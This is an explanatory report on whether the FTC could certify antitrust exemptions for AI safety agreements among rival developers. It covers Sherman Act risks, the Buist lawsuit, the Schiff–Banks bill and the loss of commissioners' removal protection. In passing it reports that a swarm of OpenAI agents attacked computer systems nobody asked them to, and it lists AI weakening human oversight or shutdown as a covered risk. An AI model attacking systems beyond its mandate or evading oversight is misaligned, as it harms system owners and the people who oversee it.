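# The FTC as certifier of AI safety agreements after the loss of removal protection

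## Why AI companies want an antitrust exemption, and what the FTC is

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a United States agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress created it in 1914 with five members, and limited both how many could belong to one party and the president's power to dismiss them. Some AI companies want permission to make AI safety agreements, in which competing developers share risk information, test jointly, or delay or limit development or release for safety reasons. Antitrust law may forbid some of these agreements. An antitrust exemption would remove that obstacle by permitting, in statute, specified conduct that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. One proposal would make the FTC the certifier, which would decide whether a particular agreement qualifies for the exemption.

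### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 federal law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A developer that decides alone to delay releasing a model does not violate Section 1. If two developers promise each other the same delay, a court can ask whether their agreement restrains trade.

Courts answer that question in one of two ways. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means the plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court will not hear evidence that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. If the plaintiff shows harm in a particular market, the defendants have to show a benefit to competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved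 the same benefit.

Much of the cooperation AI developers might want, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would probably fall under the rule of reason. A joint pause is harder to defend under antitrust law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer tells its competitors when a model fails a safety threshold, and all of them stop developing models of that type until they have dealt with the risk. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available. But it closely resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts have long treated as similar to price fixing because sellers who jointly supply less can charge more.

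A pause may also be illegal under the rule of reason, which counts only effects on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because whether competition is bad for safety was a matter for Congress. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* likewise argues that public safety is a weak defense for restraints on competition in AI. A shared testing standard would be easier to defend than a promise to release nothing for six months, because developers could argue that the standard, unlike the promise, helps buyers compare products.

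Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case:

- The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act directly, in civil suits and, against the plainest cartels, in criminal prosecutions that can send executives to prison.
- The FTC acts under its own statute, whose ban on unfair methods of competition also covers whatever the Sherman Act forbids. It can order companies to stop.
- State attorneys general can sue under federal law and under their own states' antitrust statutes.
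- Private parties, including customers, can sue under the Clayton Act of 1914 for an injunction (a court order to end the conduct) and for treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove.

Each plaintiff on this list can sue without the others' consent, so a company that has satisfied the FTC may still face suits from the other three. Each participant in an illegal agreement is also liable for all the damages, including those its partners caused.

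Company lawyers have responded with caution. Just Security reports that Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members careful about even discussing how to identify distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's. He said they had not discussed how to counter it. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models already released to the public. Felstead thinks this limit may reflect fear of regulators.

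Most of this evidence comes from the industry or from people who favor new legislation. The Just Security article, written by people who helped shape a bill on the subject, accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also keep the companies from cooperating. Others doubt that the law is as restrictive as the companies suggest. Miller, writing from private practice, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several ways to work together on safety, with differing degrees of protection. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and treat the call for an exemption as a ruse. The dispute was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or whether existing principles are enough.

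### The request of September 2026

The question became public on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face.

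The essay sets out three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, there is coordination with authoritarian governments. Antitrust law mainly affects the second step, and Amodei conceded that some forms of it were legally challenging and would need government support.

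Amodei's request was narrower than what the second step would require. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the essay called on the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Such a waiver would let rivals discuss risks, but it would not obviously cover an agreement to limit how fast each of them improves its models, and that agreement carries the greater legal danger.

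Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, backed the essay the same day and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later he added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. That remark was only about starting work, and it leaves open whether OpenAI thinks a joint limit on pace would be lawful without an exemption, though it is sometimes described as a flat disagreement with Amodei.

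President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was also suspicious.

By November Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a possible federal law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Such a limit would ease the antitrust problem, because companies do not make an agreement with one another merely by obeying the same statute. Until Congress passes one, a coordinated slowdown has to rest on private agreement, which Section 1 covers.

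### The class action

On September 18, six days after the first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they seek treble damages and an injunction.

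The plaintiffs' account of the agreement, detailed in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), rests on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and other executives' replies as acceptance. Within about an hour, Musk had written "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward.

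In July 2026 senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives have met regularly since then in a less public working group. On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

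Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. The plaintiffs add that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption, and that no agency compelled the conduct.

The theory of harm is less usual, because antitrust plaintiffs normally point to a price increase. These plaintiffs say that subscribers get less for the same monthly fee because the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

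The case has two visible weaknesses. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. Praise for an essay may fall short of a commitment, and the most concrete promise Altman made that day was to admit evaluators, which does not restrict any company's output. The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet shown up in any product. That makes past losses hard to prove, although a court can grant an injunction against a threatened loss.

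No court has ruled on any of this. As of Levine's last update, on October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, none had responded, and the judge had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the other companies' responses on October 15. The first case conference is set for December 23, 2026.

### Guidance, clearance and exemption

People on both sides of the debate use "waiver," "safe harbor" and "exemption" loosely, but the government can give companies three different things. The difference matters because private customers can sue, as they have in *Buist*, and no federal agency controls them.

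| | What it is | Example | Does it stop a private lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A general statement of how the agencies read the law and mean to enforce it | The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information | No |
| Clearance of one agreement | An agency's answer to a question about specific proposed conduct | An FTC advisory opinion or a Justice Department business review letter | No |
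| Statutory exemption | A rule, enacted by Congress, that the conduct is not a violation | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Yes, if the conduct fits the statute |

Guidance is the quickest to issue and the easiest to withdraw. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, and later asked for public comments on a replacement.

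To get clearance for a specific plan, a company describes it to the FTC or the Justice Department. The FTC responds with an advisory opinion on whether the conduct would be lawful, while the Justice Department responds with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the conduct. Just Security notes that either route often takes months, which is slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw that rival models may share.

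In April 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uneasy because the statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and in December 2015 Congress enacted an antitrust exemption for such sharing. The statute has no certifier, so companies judge for themselves whether their conduct qualifies, and a court decides later if somebody sues. The AI bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 borrows from this model.

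Congress has also given joint research partial protection from antitrust law through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the loss actually suffered. But as Felstead points out, it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't protect a joint pause.

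The FTC cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law today. It can decide not to sue and tell companies so in advance, but it cannot suspend the Sherman Act or dismiss another plaintiff's case. Only Congress could make it a certifier, by passing a law that makes FTC-certified agreements lawful, extends that protection to claims under state law, and gives the commissioners a standard to apply. Developers would then know whether an agreement was lawful before they acted on it, which they would not know under the cybersecurity model. But a few officials would decide whether some of the country's most powerful companies may stop competing on speed, so much would depend on who those officials answer to.

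### The FTC as Congress designed it

The president nominates the FTC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president chooses one of them as chair. The chair directs the staff and largely sets the agenda, but the Commission acts by majority vote. The 1914 statute gave the commissioners removal protection, meaning the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

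Presidents still had influence under this design. Five terms end in every seven years, so a president who serves four years can expect to fill about three seats, enough for a majority. But the design also gave commissioners insulation, the degree to which officials can decide a case against the president's wishes without losing office, budget or authority. A commissioner who voted against the White House kept the job. When all five seats were full, at least two members came from outside the president's party, and they could read the same files as the majority and publish a dissent.

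The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The two agencies overlap on most civil matters and agree between themselves which will investigate, but only the Justice Department handles criminal cases. A single assistant attorney general heads its Antitrust Division, and the president can dismiss that official at will. The FTC was therefore the natural choice for anyone who wanted a certifier at some distance from the White House.

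On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners, and upheld the removal of Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democratic members President Trump dismissed in March 2025. The statute still provides for five seats, staggered terms and a limit on how many commissioners may belong to one party, but that limit does not require a president to fill the remaining seats. This raises the question of whether the FTC still has the insulation that made it attractive as a certifier.

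## The case for the FTC as certifier

Only some of the arguments for making the FTC the certifier depend on whether the president can dismiss commissioners. Most of the case comes from the agency's powers and history, because the best-known writers on AI and antitrust have not proposed that the FTC do the job alone.

### Which agency the writers name

Most of those seeking help have asked the FTC and the Justice Department together for guidance, which does not require a certifier. When the two agencies invited comments on new collaboration guidelines in February 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked them to include a safe harbor for work on AI safety and security. Just Security lists similar requests from RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several others. Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin, writing for Brookings in 2024, had already urged both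 agencies to clarify their position on collaboration.

A comment from the Mercatus Center, where former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott works, proposes that both agencies presume genuine AI research ventures help competition if they keep to work such as research, testing and validation. This presumption would probably not help a joint pause. Abbott's list of what should fall outside any safe harbor, as quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, includes naked agreements on output, which serve no wider joint project.

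Writers who want an official to review a particular agreement more often propose the Justice Department than the FTC. Felstead suggested in March that developers ask the department for business review letters. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), he asked both agencies for guidance and called legislation the cleanest solution, but named no certifier. The Schiff–Banks bill would make companies notify the Justice Department before they coordinate a delay. One of the unnamed experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce mentioned FTC advisory opinions as an alternative to the Justice Department's letters, but opposed an exemption.

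Mark Thomas, who has written on AI regulation for *Lawfare*, considered the FTC and rejected it. He wants an industry body to write binding safety rules under a government supervisor, as brokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), he called for a new supervising agency, partly to avoid the FTC's "political baggage." In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (July 2026), he preferred to build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. Gavoor, in *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), expects the industry to do much of the regulating itself, with the federal government reinforcing this through its purchasing.

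The FTC-only proposal therefore lacks a prominent advocate, and its merits depend on what the agency can do.

### What the FTC would bring to the job

A certifier has to judge whether an agreement restricts competition more than its safety purpose requires, and later check whether the companies are keeping their promises. The FTC has staff for both tasks. Its Bureau of Competition investigates mergers and agreements between rivals, and its Bureau of Consumer Protection pursues unfair or deceptive practices. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division does only the competition work.

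Suppose two developers agree to hold back their next models until each passes a set of tests, and one falsely tells customers that its model passed. The FTC could withdraw its certificate and sue the company for deception. It already uses its consumer protection powers in this field. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the investigation became public one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

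Neither bureau specializes in judging whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert thinks neither antitrust agency has the expertise to weigh lost competition against other public benefits. A statute could reduce that problem by having a technical body such as CAISI judge the danger and the FTC judge whether the agreement goes further than the danger justifies.

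The FTC also has an unusual power, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to order companies to answer detailed questions about their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The Antitrust Division can compel evidence only when investigating a possible violation. In January 2024 the FTC used Section 6(b) to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies. As certifier, it could question customers and smaller rivals about a proposed slowdown, so it would not have to rely on the applicants' account. A year into the slowdown, it could ask cloud companies whether the participants had cut back their training.

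Companies might also speak more freely to the FTC, which cannot prosecute them, than to the Antitrust Division, which brings criminal cases. This advantage is modest because the FTC can pass evidence to the Justice Department, and because prosecutors have little reason to charge companies over a plan they disclosed before acting on it.

The remaining advantages come from the Commission's structure. The first is that commissioners can publish dissents. When the FTC withdrew its collaboration guidelines in December 2024, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented because the majority had neither offered a replacement nor hinted at plans for one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quoted her dissent in its May 2026 comment, by which time the agencies were working on a replacement. When an assistant attorney general overrules the staff, no dissent is published. If the FTC certified a slowdown by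 three votes to two, the minority's opinion would show courts, Congress and excluded competitors where the majority's reasoning was weakest. Only evidence from past votes can show whether minority-party members have often changed the Commission's decisions.

Long terms were part of the original argument for the agency. In *Humphrey's Executor* the Supreme Court described the commissioners as a body of experts who would gain experience through length of service. A seven-year term outlasts a presidential one, so some of the commissioners who approved an agreement could still supervise it under the next administration. One of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance from both agencies to an act of Congress because guidance was easier to amend and, arguably even now, "a step removed from direct politicization." Another wished for more confidence in how today's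 agencies would perform.

### Approving private rules: children's privacy and horse racing

The FTC already approves rules that private bodies write. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. An industry group can write its own guidelines for meeting that duty and ask the FTC to approve them as a safe harbor program. The FTC takes public comments and has to give a written answer within 180 days. To approve a program, it must find three things:

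- The guidelines protect children at least as well as the FTC's own COPPA rule.
- The program independently reviews every member at least once a year.
- The program disciplines members that break the guidelines.

An applicant can appeal the result to a federal district court.

A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule. It can also use that defense against state attorneys general, who enforce the rule too. Private parties cannot sue under COPPA. The FTC can revoke its approval if the guidelines, or the way the program applies them, are inadequate. In 2021 its staff warned one program operator, Aristotle International, that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle withdrew, and the FTC removed it from the approved list.

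An AI certifier could work much the same way. A group such as the Frontier Model Forum could submit a standard agreement on testing and delay, and developers that followed it would know their legal position in advance. But under COPPA the FTC compares privately written guidelines with an existing rule. No federal rule states how dangerous a model must be before rivals may jointly hold it back, so Congress would have to supply that standard. COPPA approval also gives no protection from antitrust law.

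The FTC supervises a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which writes national rules on racetrack safety and doping under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020. Only the Authority can propose these rules to the FTC, which publishes each one for comment and then has 60 days to decide. The FTC must approve a rule if it is consistent with the act and with the rules already in force. An approved rule has the force of federal law and overrides state law on the same subject. The Authority can punish violations, and the FTC hears appeals.

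Groups representing horse owners and trainers, along with several states, argued that Congress had given government power to a private body. The Constitution allows a private body to help regulate only if a government agency stays in charge. In November 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed, because the FTC could check the Authority's rules for consistency but could not change its policy choices. The next month Congress amended the act to let the FTC repeal, add to or modify the Authority's rules. The appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis later sided with the Authority. In July 2024 the New Orleans court accepted that the amendment had solved the rulemaking problem but held that the Authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional.

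The Supreme Court vacated all three later decisions in June 2025 without deciding the horseracing question. It told the lower courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which had just rejected a similar challenge to a telephone subsidy program.

Meanwhile the FTC tightened its supervision with a final rule, *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority Oversight* (2024), meant to keep the Authority accountable to the public and careful with money. According to the Daily Racing Form, the FTC's original proposal called for two financial reports a year, a five-year strategic plan and steps to prevent conflicts of interest.

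Thomas concludes from the case law on private bodies that a supervisor must approve every rule an AI industry body writes, and may also need the power to edit them. But according to a Cato Institute article, closer supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The constitutional problem should be smaller for an AI safety agreement that binds only the companies that sign it than for racing rules, which bind trainers and racetracks that never agreed to them. The problem would return if Congress made membership compulsory, as Thomas wants.

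### Limiting antitrust liability: joint research and national defense

COPPA and the horseracing act are not about antitrust liability. Two other statutes are, and they give the FTC a weaker role.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies can notify the FTC and the Justice Department within 90 days of signing a joint research agreement. They identify the participants and describe the venture's purpose, and the government publishes a notice. Neither agency has to make any findings or approve the agreement. For conduct the notice covers, damages under federal and state antitrust law are limited to the actual loss. If customers proved a loss of $100 million, they could recover that sum plus interest and costs, rather than $300 million in treble damages. The agencies cannot revoke this protection, but they can still sue to stop the venture.

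Felstead's (2025) *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* explains that the act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably protect a project to design shared safety tests. The act does not cover exchanges of price or sales information that the research does not reasonably require, and it guarantees rule-of-reason treatment only to companies making or performing a contract. Just Security describes the contract requirement as a serious limit, because formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving research.

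Since the act also excludes restrictions on output, Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The FTC is a natural candidate to conduct the reviews because it already receives the notices, although Felstead does not propose it for that role.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, the government can invite companies to form a voluntary agreement. The official who sponsors the agreement must certify that it is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Participants get a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases,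 including cases under similar state laws, as long as they follow the agreement's terms and do not use it for the purpose of breaking antitrust law. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials renew it. The government can end it sooner, and the defense does not cover later conduct.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored an agreement of this kind in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor one among AI developers now, without waiting for Congress. The finding under Section 708 is close to the one an AI certifier would have to make, but the attorney general makes it, after consulting the FTC's chair, who then helps to monitor the agreement. The other commissioners have no vote, so this process lacks the advantages of collective decision and published dissent.

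The FTC also keeps a register of export associations under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918. Registered associations get an antitrust exemption for their export trade, but the FTC does not approve them in advance, and the exemption does not cover restraints on trade inside the United States. None of these statutes lets the Commission decide that rivals may compete less in their home market.

### The trade practice conferences

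The FTC came closer to that role in the 1920s and 1930s. From 1919 it invited industries to trade practice conferences, where companies met under its supervision and voted on rules against practices they considered unfair. In 1926 it created a division to run the conferences. William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal later led to *Humphrey's Executor*, was one of the conferences' main supporters.

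The Commission sorted the resulting rules into two groups. Group I rules condemned conduct that the Commission considered illegal, such as false labeling and commercial bribery, and it could bring a case against a company that broke one. Group II rules recorded the industry's view of good practice. The Commission accepted these rules but could act against a violation only if the conduct also broke the law.

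Many codes covered more than dishonesty. Some discouraged companies from selling below cost or departing from their published price lists. Such rules help rivals keep prices high, though they can sound like fair dealing, because everyone can see who has offered a discount and accuse that company of breaking the code. Critics called the codes a cover for price fixing. In 1930, under pressure from the Justice Department, the Commission reopened many of the codes it had accepted and removed or weakened rules that restrained price competition.

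Congress then went further with the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which exempted industry codes from antitrust law once the president had approved them. The Supreme Court struck down that system on May 27, 1935, the same day it decided *Humphrey's Executor*, and the FTC went back to holding conferences. One of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the same worry about AI, opposing a general antitrust exemption because industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

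Defenders of the conferences reply that many of the rules dealt with deception, which harms honest competitors as well as customers. A conference could change the habits of a whole industry at once, while separate lawsuits would have taken years. The defenders add that the FTC's approval did not exempt anyone from the Sherman Act, so the Justice Department could still act against a code that went too far.

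That last point defends the conferences well but does less to support an FTC certifier. The correction in 1930 came after pressure from another agency that could still sue. An FTC certificate that worked as an exemption would remove that check unless Congress kept it. The Schiff–Banks bill keeps a version of it. According to Just Security, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a coordinated delay that was reasonably likely to increase the danger, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

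The FTC also accepted these codes while its statute contained both removal protection and the party limit. Neither rule stopped commissioners from being too generous to the industries they regulated.

### Which advantages need removal protection

The FTC's legal powers do not depend on removal protection. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss at will can still issue orders under Section 6(b) and bring deception cases, and they still cannot prosecute anyone. The staff's knowledge of markets does not depend directly on removal protection either, but it does require the agency to keep its staff and budget. Congress could require a certifier to take public comments, give written reasons and meet a deadline, as COPPA does. A court could enforce those duties whether or not the commissioners had job security.

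Presidential control may even help in one respect. The challengers in the horseracing cases complained that a private body held power without enough government control. A court may find that complaint less persuasive when the agency in charge answers to an elected president.

The loss of removal protection weakens the advantages that come from the Commission's structure. Commissioners have seven-year terms, but the president can now dismiss them at any time. They may still publish dissents, but they risk their jobs if a dissent angers the White House. A president who wanted the Commission to approve a favored company's agreement, or to reject one from a company out of favor, could dismiss the members who disagreed. Developers would also have less reason to expect a certificate to survive a change of administration.

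The loss of removal protection ends the FTC's main structural advantage over the Justice Department, whose Antitrust Division head never had that protection. Thomas argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer any agency, and that the choice now depends on expertise and institutional fit. The FTC's information powers and consumer protection work still favor it by those criteria, but Congress could give similar powers to another agency.

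## The cases against the FTC as certifier

Opponents of an FTC certifier disagree about who, if anyone, should approve AI safety agreements. Some want an independent referee and think the FTC can no longer be one because the Supreme Court ended its commissioners' protection from removal. Others would leave the decision to officials who answer to the president, and still others think no agency should approve an agreement among rivals to slow down. A new independent board might satisfy the first group, but it would not reassure the last.

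### Commissioners under threat of dismissal

Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, says that with removal protection gone, a president can now realistically threaten to dismiss an FTC member who does not rule a certain way "in a particular situation" (Axios, *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC*).

The threat of removal would affect a certifier more than an agency that mostly writes general rules. A president may not care much about the details of a rule that covers a whole industry, but a certificate would concern a few named companies, and the White House may want a favor from one of them or bear a grudge against another. The president would not have to dismiss anybody, because a commissioner who expects to lose the job over a vote may change the vote first. The public would then see what looked like an ordinary decision.

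Ben Rossen, a former FTC staff member who now works at OpenAI, concluded more broadly that anyone who wants a federal body to assess frontier models independently, and then impose binding consequences, will find that "a lot harder, if not impossible." A certifier would need less power than the regulator Rossen described, because it would not have to order anyone to do anything. But it would have to assess the danger that the companies cite as their reason for slowing down, or rely on another agency's assessment, and the president could pressure whichever agency made the assessment. OpenAI also has a stake in the question, since the FTC is investigating it and it would be a likely applicant for a certificate.

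Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who lost the case, told reporters that the issue was "not just about having bipartisan commissioners." She also wanted commissioners insulated from political interference, so that they would act as watchdogs rather than "lapdogs of the president." If a future president filled the empty seats with members of the other party, the Commission would look bipartisan again, but the president could still dismiss those members at any time, including after a vote. Slaughter's objection would stand even if Congress kept all five seats full.

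Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, thinks the agency has already given up its independence. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she says that the current chair, Andrew Ferguson, has stated plainly that Trump alone decides what the agency will do. Khan is a political opponent of the administration, and this is her account of Ferguson's position. Ferguson's own comment on AI in September was milder. Godoy reported him as saying that Trump would set AI policy for the federal government. Even that would be an odd thing for a certifier to say, because whether the leading developers may slow down together is a question of AI policy.

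Defenders of the FTC can fairly reply that the other candidates, such as the head of the Antitrust Division and the officials who run the Commerce Department's testing center, are no better protected from removal. Because the Court based its decision on the president's constitutional powers, Congress cannot restore that protection by statute or give it to a new agency that does the same work.

The reply works against proposals to move the job to another agency under the president, but not against proposals to give the decision to a court or to nobody. Hovenkamp was also describing what a president can now do to a commissioner, not comparing agencies, and that would be just as worrying if every other official in Washington faced the same threat.

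A president is most likely to interfere in the agreements for which companies most need a certifier, such as a pause by the leading developers, which could affect the stock market and competition with China. Defenders could also point out that most safety agreements would not interest the White House. Few presidents will pressure a commissioner over a shared format for incident reports.

### Officials who answer to the president

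Many conservatives do not accept that the FTC has lost much independence. According to Axios, they argue that politics always swayed independent agencies, whatever the party mix of their commissioners, and that the Supreme Court has merely acknowledged this. Conservatives had accused the FTC of overreach, especially under Biden and Khan.

Neil Chilson, a Republican and former FTC technologist, makes a more careful version of the argument. He agrees that the Commission had a long history of bipartisanship but attributes it to "leadership restraint," which he thinks eroded under Biden and is unlikely to return. On this account, the Commission's chairs chose to cooperate with the minority, though the law never required it. If he is right, removal protection contributed less to the FTC's reputation than its admirers suppose.

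Chilson expects the ruling to put more pressure on Congress to legislate instead of handing power to agencies. He does not conclude that the president should decide which agreements are lawful. But if his account is right, people who do want a presidential officer in charge no longer have to explain why they would give up an independent alternative.

The case for giving the decision to the president rests on the stakes. A pause could end the United States' lead over China or prevent a catastrophe, and the evidence may include classified intelligence. Presidents already make decisions of this kind about weapons and export controls. Voters can punish a president who gets one wrong, but not a commissioner in the fifth year of a seven-year term. A single official can also act faster than a commission whose members have to agree on an opinion.

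But a president's control over the Antitrust Division poses the same kind of threat that Hovenkamp describes. The administration dismissed Gail Slater, who ran the division, in February 2026. Techdirt's *MAGA's Always Bogus "Antitrust Movement" Comes To A Screeching Halt* (2026) reports that she had clashed repeatedly with key officials. Techdirt is openly hostile to the administration, and the clashes do not prove that a particular case led to her dismissal. Her dismissal does show that the head of the division can lose the job after disagreeing with more powerful colleagues. Congress is considering a bill that would send AI companies' notices to the head of the division.

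### What the Schiff–Banks bill would do

Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced S. 5105 on July 23, 2026, and its House companion, H.R. 9914, followed the same day. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), soon listed five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version.

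Suppose two developers find that their next models can improve themselves with little human help, and they want to stop training for four months while they work on controls. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, they would first have to show that their worry is a covered risk. The bill lists six:

- A foreign adversary, such as China, steals, distills, weaponizes or secretly develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
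- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health and safety.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or greatly helps to improve other AI, without human direction, and this creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
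- An AI system is open to unauthorized access that could lead to one of those harms or would benefit a foreign adversary.

The self-improvement clause would probably cover the two developers, and it covers much of what Amodei wants to slow down. But companies must identify a specific risk on the list, so they could not use the exemption for a pause over job losses, election misinformation, or a general feeling that progress is too fast.

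Next, the developers would have to notify the government. Companies must give notice if they agree to delay or limit AI, but not if they only share information or assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff. The exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI is wide. It covers training, development and testing as well as release, so rivals could agree to stop work on a model long before customers knew about it.

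The notice goes only to the assistant attorney general who heads the Antitrust Division. It has to describe the specific risk and the scope of the proposed restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, so the developers could stop training as soon as they sent the notice. By comparison, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days after they notify the antitrust agencies. The bill also sets no maximum length for a pause and does not require the participants to report on its progress.

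The companies would therefore judge for themselves whether they qualified, as under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, and the assistant attorney general would not be a certifier.

Few people might know enough to sue, because the Justice Department would have to withhold the notice from the public. The department could use the notice only for the injunction cases that the bill allows, which, read literally, would stop it from passing the notice to the FTC or to the technical experts at the Commerce Department. For joint research ventures, by contrast, the government publishes a notice. The Senate bill's sponsors presumably want to keep foreign adversaries from reading about unrepaired weaknesses in American models. That is a good reason to hide the technical details, but a weaker reason to hide the fact that two companies have agreed to stop competing for four months.

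If customers did find out and sue, the exemption would be an affirmative defense. The companies would have to prove that, more likely than not, they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition of "exclusive purpose", no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct could serve any other aim.

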